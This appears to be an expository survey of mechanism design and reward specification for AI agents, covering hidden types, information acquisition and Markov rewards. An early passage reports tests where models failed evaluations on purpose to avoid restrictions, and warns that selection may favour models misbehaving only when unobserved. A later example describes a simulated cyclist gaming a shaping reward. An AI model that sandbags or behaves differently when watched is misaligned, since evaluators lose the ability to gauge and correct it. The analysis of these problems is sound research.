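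Checking pairs of signals is enough under strict single crossing. Saks and Yu showed that it is also enough when there are finitely many actions and the agent's possible preferences form a convex set, a result that *Convex Choice* (2024) generalises. In the table, the agent has only three possible sets of expected utilities. If it could also have any weighted average of them, and the target prescribed A, B or C for each, the target could have a profitable cycle only if it also had a profitable swap between two signals. Frongillo and Kash give another proof of Saks and Yu's result, using power diagrams.

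### What "preferences" means for an AI

The reward −2bx works only if the principal knows b. If she overestimates it by 0.2, the agent chooses σ − 0.2. Bergemann and colleagues also study AI systems whose preferences and abilities are both unknown to their developers. Their paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

In their account, an AI's preferences might be whatever its training reinforced, or just a compact description of its choices, provided these are stable and consistent enough to look like maximisation. They cite evidence that the choices of larger models fit a utility function better than those of smaller ones. They also note that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, in which case the results apply to one prompt at a time.

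The theory also assumes that the AI knows its own preferences and abilities and responds to incentives as well as it can. Such an AI might fail a test on purpose to get better treatment later. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models did this after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of their knowledge. They add that selection could produce similar behaviour without planning. If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the remaining models may be those that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

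### Hiding ability without faking it

In this model, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its initial beliefs about the state, and how informative its signals are. The agent knows its type and makes a report about it. The principal then recommends an action for each possible signal and sets a reward that depends on the report. Finally, the agent sees its signal and acts. The report can be anything the principal observes before deployment, such as a test score, an interview or the agent's record on earlier tasks.

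An agent can underperform on a test but can't exceed its ability, so it can pass for a less able agent but not a more able one. Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. Whatever the principal can achieve with any system of tests, messages and rewards, she can also achieve by asking the agent for its type and making it optimal for the agent to answer honestly and follow her recommendation.

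This is because the principal can work out how each type would behave in any such system. It can then ask the agent for its type, apply the rewards that type would have received, and recommend the actions it would have taken. An able agent gains nothing by claiming to be a weak one. It can do anything on a test that a weak agent can, so it could already have copied the weak agent's messages in the original system, and doing so would have been no better for it than its original behaviour.

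This argument can fail for other kinds of lie. Suppose people can exaggerate their age by at most one year, and a club wants to admit everyone aged 18 or over and no one younger. If it admits people who say they are 18, it lets in 17-year-olds. If it admits only people who claim to be at least 19, it gets exactly the members it wants, but only because the 18-year-olds lie. No rule that relies on honest answers can achieve the same result.

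The difference is that a 17-year-old can pass for 18 and an 18-year-old for 19, but a 17-year-old can't pass for 19. When agents can only hide ability, if one agent can pass for a second and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) traces the general condition to Green and Laffont, who called it the Nested Range Condition. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that without the revelation principle, finding the principal's best system is NP-hard, even with only two outcomes and agents that all want the same thing.

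### Lying first and disobeying later

An agent can lie about its type and then ignore the recommendation that follows, so the principal must deter this combination as well as lies and disobedience separately. Suppose two types of agent have the same abilities but different biases, 0.1 and 0.4. All states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the principal wants both types to choose x = σ. She offers the reward −0.2x to an agent that reports a bias of 0.1 and −0.8x to one that reports 0.4, and forbids actions below 0 or above 1. The table shows each type's expected utility, including the reward.

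| True bias | Honest report | False report, then x = σ | False report, then its own best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.41 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | −0.56 | −0.26 | −0.18 |

The more biased agent prefers to lie, because the correction for a small bias reduces its payoff less. The principal cannot make both agents honest by adding a fixed bonus for reporting 0.4. After claiming a bias of 0.1, the more biased agent would choose σ + 0.3, or 1 if σ + 0.3 exceeds 1, so it needs a bonus of at least 0.38 to be honest. The other agent starts lying if the bonus exceeds 0.22. If agents that lied still had to choose x = σ, a bonus of 0.30 would be just enough to stop the more biased agent from lying without tempting the other.

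Bergemann and colleagues handle this with a second cycle condition. For each type, they calculate the expected utility from every report it could make, assuming it then takes its best action. The condition requires that no cycle of false reports raises the total. The fixed bonuses cancel around the cycle, as the rewards for actions did before. Here, if the two agents swap reports, their total rises by 0.16, which violates the condition.

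Their Proposition 2 combines the two conditions. The principal can obtain a given behaviour with rewards that depend only on the report and the action if and only if

- for each type, no cycle of signals is profitable, and
- she can choose the rewards for actions so that no cycle of false reports is profitable either.

The choice in the second condition matters because several reward schedules may produce the same honest behaviour but differ in how much they attract an agent that lies. Tian (2026) keeps this nested structure in a model with many periods in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*.

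In a cycle of false reports, each agent must be able to pass for the next. An able agent can pass for a weak one, but no sequence of false reports leads back from the weak agent to the able one, so cycles arise only among agents that can all pass for one another, such as the two above.

Now suppose the less biased agent is also weaker and can't take an action above 0.7, while the more biased agent can take any action up to 1. The weaker agent can no longer claim to be the stronger one, so the principal can raise the bonus for a high score as much as she needs. With the same rewards as before, and actions above 0.7 forbidden after a low score, a bonus of 0.32 is enough to stop the stronger agent from underperforming. The principal then gets x = σ from the stronger agent, and from the weaker one whenever it can take that action.

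### Limits on what the agent may do

A bonus works only if the agent cares about the reward. Someone who deploys a finished AI system may be able to set only its permissions, such as how much it can spend. Bergemann and colleagues study this case with the same utility functions. The agent has ability c and bias b, and the principal limits its action, so the agent chooses the smallest of σ + b, c and the limit. The principal knows how bias varies with ability, but doesn't know this agent's ability.

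If she did know, her best limit would be 1 − b, or the agent's ability if that is lower. A limit of 1 − b binds in all states from 1 − 2b to 1. It is the midpoint of that range, so raising it slightly would help in the states above it as much as it would hurt in the states below it.

Of the same two agents, one has ability 0.7 and bias 0.1, and the other has ability 1 and bias 0.4. The best limits are 0.7 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The more able agent would prefer the higher limit, which would raise its expected utility from −0.17 to −0.11. So it underperforms on the test, gets the limit of 0.7, and then acts on its true bias of 0.4.

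To prevent this, the principal must make sure that a higher score never leads to a lower limit. If the two types of agent are equally common, she does best by giving both a limit of 0.7, so she doesn't need the test. If four in five agents are the more able type, the best common limit falls to 0.64.

The test becomes useful when the biases are reversed. The best limits are then 0.6 for the less able agent and 0.9 for the more able one. The less able agent would like the higher limit but can't pass the test. This table gives the principal's average loss, the mean of (x − σ)², when the two agents are equally common.

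| Principal's policy | Loss if the more able agent is more biased | Loss if it is less biased |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.066 | 0.0438 |
| Best common limit | 0.047 | 0.0435 |
| Best limits based on a test | 0.047 | 0.0417 |
| Best limits if she knew each agent's ability | 0.045 | 0.0417 |

Proposition 3 extends this to a continuous range of abilities. If bias falls as ability rises, the principal does as well with a test as she would with full knowledge. If bias rises with ability, a test does not improve on the best common limit. When that limit binds, its distance from 1 is the root-mean-square bias of the agents able to exceed it. If bias rises and then falls, agents in some middle range of ability share a limit, while the most able can earn a higher one by proving their ability.

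The proposition covers only upper limits on the action, which Bergemann and colleagues say are not always the best permissions but come close in simulations. It also requires the principal to know how bias varies with ability, which she can't learn from a test of ability alone. If she mistakenly believes that more able agents are less biased, she will offer higher limits for higher scores, and the most biased agents will have an incentive to earn them.

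## Inducing an agent to gather the right information

So far the agent has received its signal without choosing it or using any resources to get it. But an animal has to stop and sniff a fruit, and a doctor has to decide which tests to order. When the agent chooses what to learn and uses its own resources to learn it, its utility function affects what it knows as well as what it does.

A utility function that works for a given signal can then fail. For fruit with a bad record, any eating penalty between 0.2 and 0.71 made the animal eat only the sweet-smelling fruit. Suppose that sniffing takes effort. An animal that doesn't sniff leaves the fruit and gets 0, so sniffing is worth the utility it expects from eating the fruit that smells sweet. It expects 35% of fruit to smell sweet and each of those to give a payoff of 0.71 before the penalty, so with a penalty of p it values a sniff at 0.25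 − 0.35p.

| Penalty for eating | Value of a sniff to the animal | Value of a sniff to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.075 |

If sniffing lowers the payoff by 0.05, an animal with a penalty of 0.7 doesn't sniff and misses fruit worth eating. If sniffing lowers it by 0.1, an animal with a penalty of 0.3 sniffs when it isn't worth it. Only a penalty of 0.5 gives sniffing the right value.

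The scale of the utilities now matters too. Likelihood weighting gave the animal 0.25 for eating nourishing fruit and −0.75 for eating toxic fruit. These are half the utilities it gets with a penalty of 0.5, so it makes the same choices after every smell but values a sniff at only 0.0375. The principal can correct this by dividing the weights by P(s), the probability of her signal, which is one half here. Then, for any way of gathering information and acting on it, the agent's average utility equals her expected payoff given s. If she also cares about the cost of gathering information, and that cost doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, the agent will choose the signal she would have chosen. Her signal and the agent's must still be independent given the state.

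### How the stakes set the amount learned

Economists often use a model called rational inattention, in which the agent can choose any signal structure and the cost is proportional to the expected fall in its uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each state. With two states, entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and about 0.69 when it considers the states equally likely. The cost is λ times the difference between the entropy of the agent's prior (its beliefs before it learns anything) and the average entropy of its posteriors.

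Suppose action A is right in state H and B is right in state L. The agent gets k for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, and it initially thinks the states are equally likely. If it learns enough to be right with probability q, a small increase in q adds k per unit to its expected payoff, and the extra learning subtracts λ ln(q/(1 − q)) per unit. It stops learning when the two amounts are equal, so the odds that it is right are e^(k/λ) to 1. With λ = 0.72, the odds are 4 to 1 when k = 1, and doubling k squares them.

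| Utility of a right action (k) | How often the agent is right | Cost of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.48 |

A principal who writes the utility function and doesn't care about the agent's effort can therefore get as close to perfect accuracy as she likes by raising the stakes. The remaining problems arise when she can't do this, for instance because the agent already has preferences and she can only add a reward for each action.

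### An agent with different beliefs

Now fix k at 1 and suppose the principal thinks H has a probability of 0.8. She gets 1 when the agent is right and loses nothing from its effort. When learning is worthwhile, the agent learns until its probability of H is either 0.8 or 0.2, whatever its prior. An agent that shares her beliefs starts at 0.8, so it learns nothing and always takes A. She can do better with an agent whose beliefs differ from hers.

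| Agent's prior probability of H | How often it is right in H | How often it is right in L | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44% | 95% | 0.546 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 0.800 |
| 0.67 | 93% | 53% | 0.853 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0.800 |

The agent with a prior of 0.67 does best because it is uncertain enough to investigate but focuses mostly on the state the principal thinks more likely. An agent with a prior of 0.3 also investigates, but it guards against the wrong mistake and does worse than one that learns nothing.

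We can find the best prior exactly. Write P for the principal's probability of H and o for the agent's prior odds, and let r = e^(1/λ), which is 4 here. As long as the agent learns something, the principal's average payoff is

r/(r² − 1) · [r − P/o − (1 − P)o]

This is highest when o² = P/(1 − P), so the agent's odds should be the square root of the principal's. Her odds are 4 to 1, so the agent's should be 2 to 1. The rule doesn't depend on λ, but it does depend on how much the principal cares about the agent's effort. If she cared about it as much as the agent does, she would want an agent with her own beliefs, because the agent would then be solving her problem.

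If natural selection is the principal and mental effort has no direct effect on fitness, the rule implies that people should treat a probability of 0.8 as 0.67 and one of 0.2 as 0.33. This resembles Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. However, thinking takes time and energy, so it presumably does affect fitness directly.

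### When a bonus does the same as a belief

The principal can get the same result from an agent that shares her prior of 0.8 by giving it a bonus of 0.29 for taking B. The bonus makes B attractive enough to be worth investigating. The agent then takes B if its probability of H falls to 0.33 and A if that probability rises to 0.89, and in each state it is right exactly as often as the agent with a prior of 0.67.

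If the agent's signal were fixed, this bonus could only do harm. For example, an agent that assigned H a probability of 0.6 would take B, although A is more likely to be right. The bonus helps here because it changes what the agent learns, and at both resulting posteriors the agent still takes the action that is more likely to be right.

The two methods are equivalent because neither changes how well the agent can tell the states apart. In every row of the last table where the agent learns something, its odds of being right in H times its odds of being right in L equal 16, which is r². A different prior or a bonus moves the agent along the curve where this product is 16, trading accuracy in one state for accuracy in the other. Combining the two methods keeps the agent on the same curve, so the principal's best payoff is still 0.853. She can do better only by raising the stakes, which wouldn't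 be worthwhile here if she had to pay for it herself. Paying an extra 0.1 for each right action would raise the accuracy of the agent with a prior of 0.67 from 85.3% to 86.7%, but would cost her 0.087.

The equivalence extends to N states and N actions under these conditions:

- The cost of learning is proportional to the expected fall in entropy.
- Each state has its own right action. The agent values all right actions equally and all wrong actions equally.
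- The principal can choose any prior for the agent, or any set of bonuses and penalties for its actions.

A prior can replace any bonus. If the principal wants the agent to expect to take action i with frequency βᵢ, she can give it a prior of (1 + (r − 1)βᵢ)/(N + r − 1) for the state in which that action is right. In the example, the best agent expects to take A 7/9 of the time, and the formula gives a prior of 2/3. Each set of frequencies leads to one pattern of choices across the states, and these patterns include every one that bonuses can produce. The formula doesn't depend on the principal's own payoffs, so the equivalence holds whatever they are.

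A bonus for an action can sometimes induce behaviour that no change of prior can. Suppose we add a safe action C that gives the agent 0.6 in both states. The agent never takes C, whatever its prior, because it prefers to learn more when it is uncertain and to take A or B when it isn't. But if it starts with a prior of 0.5, a bonus of 0.1 for C makes it take C without learning anything. Bonuses and penalties can also reproduce any behaviour that a change of prior would cause, as long as the agent gives every state some probability.

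### Paying for what the agent learns

The principal can control the agent's learning much more closely when the agent's utility function depends on both the action and the state. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) study a principal who hires an agent to investigate and report. She can't see how he investigates or what he finds, but she eventually learns the true state and can pay him based on his report and that state. They prove she can get him to acquire any information she likes and report it honestly, provided the information never makes him certain that a state is impossible.

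The proof constructs the payments. Plotted against the agent's belief, the cost of each posterior is a curve that bends upwards, while his expected pay for a given report is a straight line. For each posterior the principal wants, she chooses the line tangent to the curve at that point. The line is below the curve everywhere else, so any other posterior would cost the agent more than the report earned him. With entropy costs, the payment is λ ln q(σ) plus a constant, where q(σ) is the probability the agent reported for the state that occurred.

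When each posterior leads to a different action, the action can take the place of the report. Suppose the principal wants the agent that starts at 0.8, and learns nothing under U = y, to take A when its probability of H reaches 0.95 and B when it falls to 0.2. With the same λ, these utilities induce it:

| | State H | State L |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from A | 2.12 | 0 |
| Utility from B | 1 | 2 |

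The agent is then right 92% of the time. It cannot always be right, because that would require a posterior of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

For the target to be the agent's only best choice, the posteriors must also be linearly independent. Xia gives roughly this condition, together with a strictly convex cost. If the principal wanted posteriors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in a problem with two states, the agent could drop the middle one and reach the other two more often, at no loss. Like a coin toss between two actions, the target is an average of several ways of learning that the agent likes equally, so it can't be strictly best.

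### Why hidden effort is different

Whitmeyer and Zhang contrast their result with the standard model of hidden effort, where some effort levels can't be implemented. In the earlier example, the agent could replace middle effort with a coin toss between low and high effort, at a lower cost. In their model, an agent that gathers information has no less costly substitute. For its actions to match the states as often as the target requires, it needs at least as much information as the target requires, and more information never costs less. No undetectable deviation therefore costs less than the target, so Hermalin and Katz's condition always holds.

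This depends on the cost model. Each posterior has a cost that rises ever faster as the posterior moves away from the prior, and the total cost is the average across posteriors. Suppose instead that any investigation costs 1, however much the agent learns, and that the principal wants it to learn just enough to be right 60% of the time when the two states are equally likely. The agent could investigate fully one time in five and guess at random otherwise. It would also be right 60% of the time in each state, at an average cost of 0.2. No utility function could prevent this, for the same reason that no reward could induce middle effort.

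The other important assumption is that the principal can eventually verify the state, which Whitmeyer and Zhang admit is hard to justify. Baseball scouts, for example, get bonuses if a player they recommended makes the team, so their pay depends on the club's decision and not directly on the player's true ability. This kind of pay may be unable to induce some investigations.

Xia analyzes the case where the principal has only a noisy measure of the state. In the earlier example with three diseases, this measure could be a test that identifies disease 1 but can't distinguish disease 2 from disease 3. Xia's condition then implies that, with entropy costs, the principal can induce an investigation only if it never changes the relative odds of diseases 2 and 3. She can pay the agent to find out whether the patient has disease 1, but not which of the other two it is. Xia assumes that the agent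 can learn about the measure only by learning about the state. If the agent could predict the test's errors, it might study those instead of the patient.

### Choosing how the agent reads its signal

The principal may also be able to choose how strongly the agent responds to a signal it already has. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, considers an organisation hiring from candidates who differ in how closely they think the signal is related to the state. The candidates agree with the organisation about how often each state and each signal occurs. An overconfident employee thinks the signal reveals more about the state than it does.

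The principal's payoff is −(x − σ)², so she wants the action x to equal the state σ. The employee wants it to equal a(σ), which rises with the state but may differ from it, so he chooses his best estimate of a(σ). His confidence affects only how his actions vary with the signal. It can't change his average action, because he has the right beliefs about how often each state occurs.

In one of Espitia's examples, the state is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the signal is right 80% of the time, and a(σ) = 3 + σ/3. The employee therefore adjusts too little.

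| Who decides | Action after a low signal | Action after a high signal | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal, if she could see the signal | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| An employee who reads the signal correctly | 3.67 | 5.67 | 20.1 |
| An employee who thinks the signal is always right | 3 | 6.33 | 17.9 |
| The principal, without the signal | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The most overconfident employee is best here, because his overreaction to the signal partly offsets his reluctance to adjust. Espitia shows that an employee who reads the signal correctly is best if and only if the expected gap between his preferred action and the principal's is the same after every signal. With two states and two signals, the principal wants an overconfident employee if a(σ) rises by less than the state does, and an underconfident one if it rises by more. For example, a manager who is reluctant to penalise poor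 performance should be overconfident about his evidence. A nuclear plant's risk manager should be underconfident if he agrees with the director when danger is high but wants too few precautions when it is low.

A principal who could attach any reward to any action wouldn't need this method. In the example, she could reward the employee for choosing 2 and 8, since both his preferred action and hers rise with the signal. Beliefs become useful when rewards cost her money. Espitia finds that she should use both beliefs and payments if the average gap isn't too large and the right beliefs can make the gap equal after both signals. Beliefs even out the gap and payments reduce its average size, so she pays the same amount for both recommended actions. If the employee read the signal correctly, she would need to pay different amounts for different actions, unless the gap was already equal.

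Espitia's employee can't choose what to learn. If he could, overconfidence might make him investigate less, because he thinks he already knows enough, or more, because he overrates what he would find. He also has to stay overconfident as he gains experience. He can see how often each signal and each state occurs without discovering his mistake, but if he regularly saw which state followed which signal, he could work out how reliable the signal is.

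## Inducing behaviour over many steps

So far the agent has acted only once. An agent that acts repeatedly also has to consider how each action affects the situations it will face later. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent sees the state σ, takes an action x and receives a reward r(σ, x). The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent maximises its expected discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one now, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted sum of 10.

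Over many steps, the behaviour to induce is a policy, which gives an action for each state. The utility function is replaced by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy's value is the discounted sum of rewards the agent expects from following it.

### Inducing a single policy

If the agent sees the state, a Markov reward can induce any single policy. The principal gives a reward of 1 for the prescribed action in each state and 0 for any other. An agent that follows the policy gets the maximum reward at every step, and any departure reduces its total reward. As with the automaton that chose once, the principal has to know the right action in every state.

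The reward must also be able to depend on the action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes two environments with the same states and actions. The target is to take action A in state 1 and B in state 2. In one environment, A keeps the agent where it is and B moves it to the other state, so an agent that follows the target ends up staying in state 1. In the other environment, the effects are reversed and it ends up staying in state 2. A reward that depends only on the state can induce the target in either environment, but no single reward of this kind works in both. A reward of 1 for each prescribed action works in both environments.

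### Day and night

Sometimes the principal would accept any of several policies. Suppose an animal can search for either food or water during the day, and make the same choice at night. Day and night alternate regardless of what it does. The animal needs both, so the principal would accept either food by day and water at night or the reverse, and wants both of these policies to rank above always searching for food and always searching for water.

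No Markov reward achieves this. A policy's value is what it earns by day plus what it earns at night. Together, the two good policies include both daytime searches and both night-time searches, and so do the two bad ones. The values of the good policies therefore add up to the same total as those of the bad policies, whatever the rewards. But if both good policies had higher values than both bad ones, the good policies' total would be higher.

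This is a version of an example from Abel and colleagues. We can also see the problem by counting how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The table shows these visit frequencies for γ = 0.9, starting during the day.

| Policy (day, night) | Food by day | Water by day | Food at night | Water at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, water | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
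| Water, food | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Food, food | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Water, water | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

A policy's value is the sum of its visit frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so these frequencies have the same role as the joint distribution of action and state in a single choice. The first two rows have the same total as the last two. An animal that tosses a coin once to choose between the good policies therefore has the same expected frequencies as an animal that does so with the bad policies, and no Markov reward can favour one over the other.

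*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that some Markov reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable policies' frequencies equals a weighted average of the unacceptable policies' frequencies.

The two good policies can't both beat the two bad ones even if the states don't alternate. Abel and colleagues state that this holds for every discount factor and every rule for how the states change. This is because an agent can improve any policy that isn't optimal by changing its action in just one state. Changing either good policy in one state gives a bad policy, so if the good policies both beat the bad ones, they must both be optimal. Food and water are then equally good choices in each state, which makes the bad policies optimal too.

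The principal could avoid the problem by choosing one of the good policies and giving a reward of 1 for each of its actions. If she chooses food by day and water at night, that policy earns 10, searching only for food earns 5.26, and the other good policy earns 0. An animal that fails to learn the best policy might then settle for one that leaves it without water. Skalse and Abate (2024) give this reason in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* for studying whether a reward ranks all policies correctly. In complex problems such as robotics, an agent often can't find the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the others.

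### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues consider three ways for the principal to say what she wants:

- She can list the acceptable policies, which should all be optimal, while every other policy is worse.
- She can rank policies, leaving some pairs uncompared.
- She can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For instance, she might want the agent to reach a goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least a subgoal in under 20.

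They prove that each of these includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. The alternating example alone shows this for all three.

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal ones. The principal must be able to list the acceptable actions for each state separately, so that a policy is acceptable whenever it takes only listed actions. This rules out the instruction "always go in the same direction" on a grid, because if going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, so is going north in some places and east in others.

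More sets of acceptable policies can be induced if those policies only need higher value than the rest and can differ in value from each other. Suppose the principal would accept any policy except searching only for water. A reward of 1 for each search for food gives the three acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one a value of 0. But no reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good without making the unacceptable one just as good.

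Abel and colleagues find a reward using a linear programme much like the one for a single choice. The unknowns are the rewards r(σ, x), and the coefficients come from the visit frequencies. For a list of acceptable policies, the programme requires them all to have the same value. It then maximises the margin by which this value exceeds that of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. If the largest margin is positive, the solution is a suitable reward; otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

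Checking the neighbours is enough because the agent can reach an optimal policy from any other policy by changing one state's action at a time, without ever lowering the value. If the agent starts from an acceptable policy, these changes can't lead out of the acceptable set, because every neighbour outside it is worse, so some optimal policy is acceptable. If the agent starts from an unacceptable policy, the changes leading to that optimal policy must pass through one of these neighbours, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 policies, but a single acceptable policy has only 20 neighbours.

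The procedure takes time polynomial in the length of the principal's list. If she wants to rank all 59,049 policies, that list is already long, and its length triples with each extra state. The polynomial bound also requires that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with finitely many reward values is NP-hard.

They also tried the procedure on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Failures were more common when the sets contained more policies or when the policies differed more from one another.

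### Rankings that no Markov reward reproduces

In the animal's problem, the principal has two objectives. If she totals the searches for food and for water separately and ranks policies by the smaller total, both good policies score 4.74 and both bad ones score 0. Skalse and Abate prove that when a ranking combines several reward totals, a Markov reward can reproduce it only if some weighted sum of those totals does. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out giving one objective absolute priority over another, or maximising one while keeping another above a minimum.

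A reward with two components can express absolute priority if the second component matters only when the first is tied. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which preferences require such a reward. The optimal policies still have many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards.

A Markov reward also can't express most attitudes to risk. Economists usually represent risk aversion by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate show that if two Markov rewards rank every possible trajectory the same way and γ is at least 0.5, one total is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markov reward has a total equal to the logarithm of another's, unless the total never varies. This result can fail if the environment allows only some trajectories, but the principal would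 have to know the environment in detail to exploit this.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which avoiding risk requires memory. An agent receives a first reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the principal scores a policy by its average undiscounted total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. An agent can follow this better policy only if the state records the first reward. If it does, the principal can give a reward of 1 for each prescribed action, as before.

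Finally, Skalse and Abate consider instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". For any environment, some Markov reward ranks policies as the instruction requires, but no single reward does so in every environment, because whether the agent can return from a state depends on where its actions lead. The principal would have to find the states it can't return from and penalise them herself.

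### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

A principal may want to add intermediate rewards to help an agent learn. If the agent acts only once, she can add any amount that doesn't depend on its action without changing which action is best. Over many steps, an extra reward for being in a certain state can change the best policy, because the agent can go there to collect it. Klassen's slides on reward shaping (2016) describe a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its destination but not penalised for moving away.

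Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add rewards that avoids this. The principal chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds this reward when the agent moves from σ to σ′:

F(σ, σ′) = γΦ(σ′) − Φ(σ)

In the discounted sum of these rewards, the potential of each state the agent enters appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(σ₀), where σ₀ is the starting state. Adding these rewards therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, in every environment.

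Suppose the cyclist starts 10 metres from its destination, moves at most one metre per step, and has γ = 0.9. Let the potential be minus the distance. Moving from 10 metres to 9 earns 0.9 × (−9) + 10 = 1.9, and moving back earns 0.9 × (−10) + 9 = 0. Going back and forth forever is worth 1.9/(1 − 0.81) = 10. Staying still earns 1 at every step, which is also worth 10. Riding straight to the destination is worth 10 too, so the extra rewards give the cyclist no reason to circle.

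Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any change other than adding a potential-based reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number could make the agent choose a worse policy in some environment. A principal who knows the environment has more freedom. For example, she can penalise an action that the best policy never takes, although that action might be the right one in another environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

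Potentials can still affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner that doesn't get them but starts with the potential added to its estimates of how good each action is. A good potential therefore works like a good first guess at those estimates.

The guarantee requires the reward to depend on the true state. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) presents a model that computes rewards from camera images. Two different states can produce the same image, which breaks the guarantee, although the cameras usually captured the entire scene in the tests. Giving the reward model a memory of earlier images can restore the guarantee.

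### Rewards that depend on history

Memory also solves the problem of the animal that needs both food and water. Suppose it earns 1 whenever it searches for something different from last time, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, both good policies are worth 9, because they earn 1 at every step after the first, and both bad policies are worth 0.

This reward isn't Markov if the state is only day or night, because the reward for searching for water at night is 1 if the last search was for food and 0 if it was for water. If the state also records the last search, the reward depends only on the current state and action, and standard methods apply. Miura's solution needs no memory. It gives a reward of 1 for each search for water and, instead of maximising the total, accepts any policy whose total is between 2 and 8. The good policies have totals of 4.74 and 5.26, and the bad ones have totals of 0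 and 10. However, an animal that searches at random would also be accepted, because its total is 5.

Bowling and colleagues show that if the principal's preferences over histories satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, a reward with complete memory can make the agent rank policies exactly as she does. The axioms let her assign each history h a utility u(h), and she can set the reward at each step to the change in utility, u(after) − u(before). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant.

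They also identify the extra axiom that makes memory unnecessary. Under this axiom, an earlier step can shrink the difference in value between two futures by a fixed factor, but it can't reverse which is better. The animal's needs violate it, because searching for water is better after food and worse after water.

A policy that depends on the full history can take a lot of memory to store. With two actions per step, there are over a million possible sequences of 20 actions. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that writing down a policy for every history may be infeasible, and instead computes the agent's choice for one history at a time.

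Often the agent needs to remember very little. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. The agent can track this with one yes-or-no variable. A reward machine is a small automaton that stores such facts. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), it holds just enough memory to make the reward Markov again.

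For an agent that dislikes variance, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that adding one number to the state is enough, a fixed target minus the rewards received so far. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines the general question of how little the principal can add to the state and still evaluate her preferences step by step.

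An agent can do worse by ignoring history even when its objective looks simple. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that makes k attempts at a task and is scored only on the best one. How much risk it should take on a later attempt depends on how the earlier ones went. In some problems, the best policy that uses this history beats every policy that ignores it by a constant factor.

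Reward machines can't express everything either. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify an objective. They find, for example, that reward machines and temporal logic formulas, which describe what must happen always or eventually, can each express tasks that the other can't. Some of the 17 can express everything that those ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, observe that much of the interest in Markov rewards has come from how easy they are to compute with and has had little to do with how much they can express.

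## Checking the utility function against unknown or changing beliefs

The principal has to know the agent's posterior after each signal to build either an action bonus or a utility function that matches her own expected payoffs. She may be wrong about these posteriors, or the agent may later learn more than she planned for. A utility function that works whatever the agent believes would be safest, but very few exist.

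### What works for every belief

Suppose first that the principal has no information of her own. She wants the agent to rank any two actions as she would if she shared its belief, whatever that belief is. U = y meets this requirement, as does any positive multiple of y plus any term that depends on the state but not on the action.

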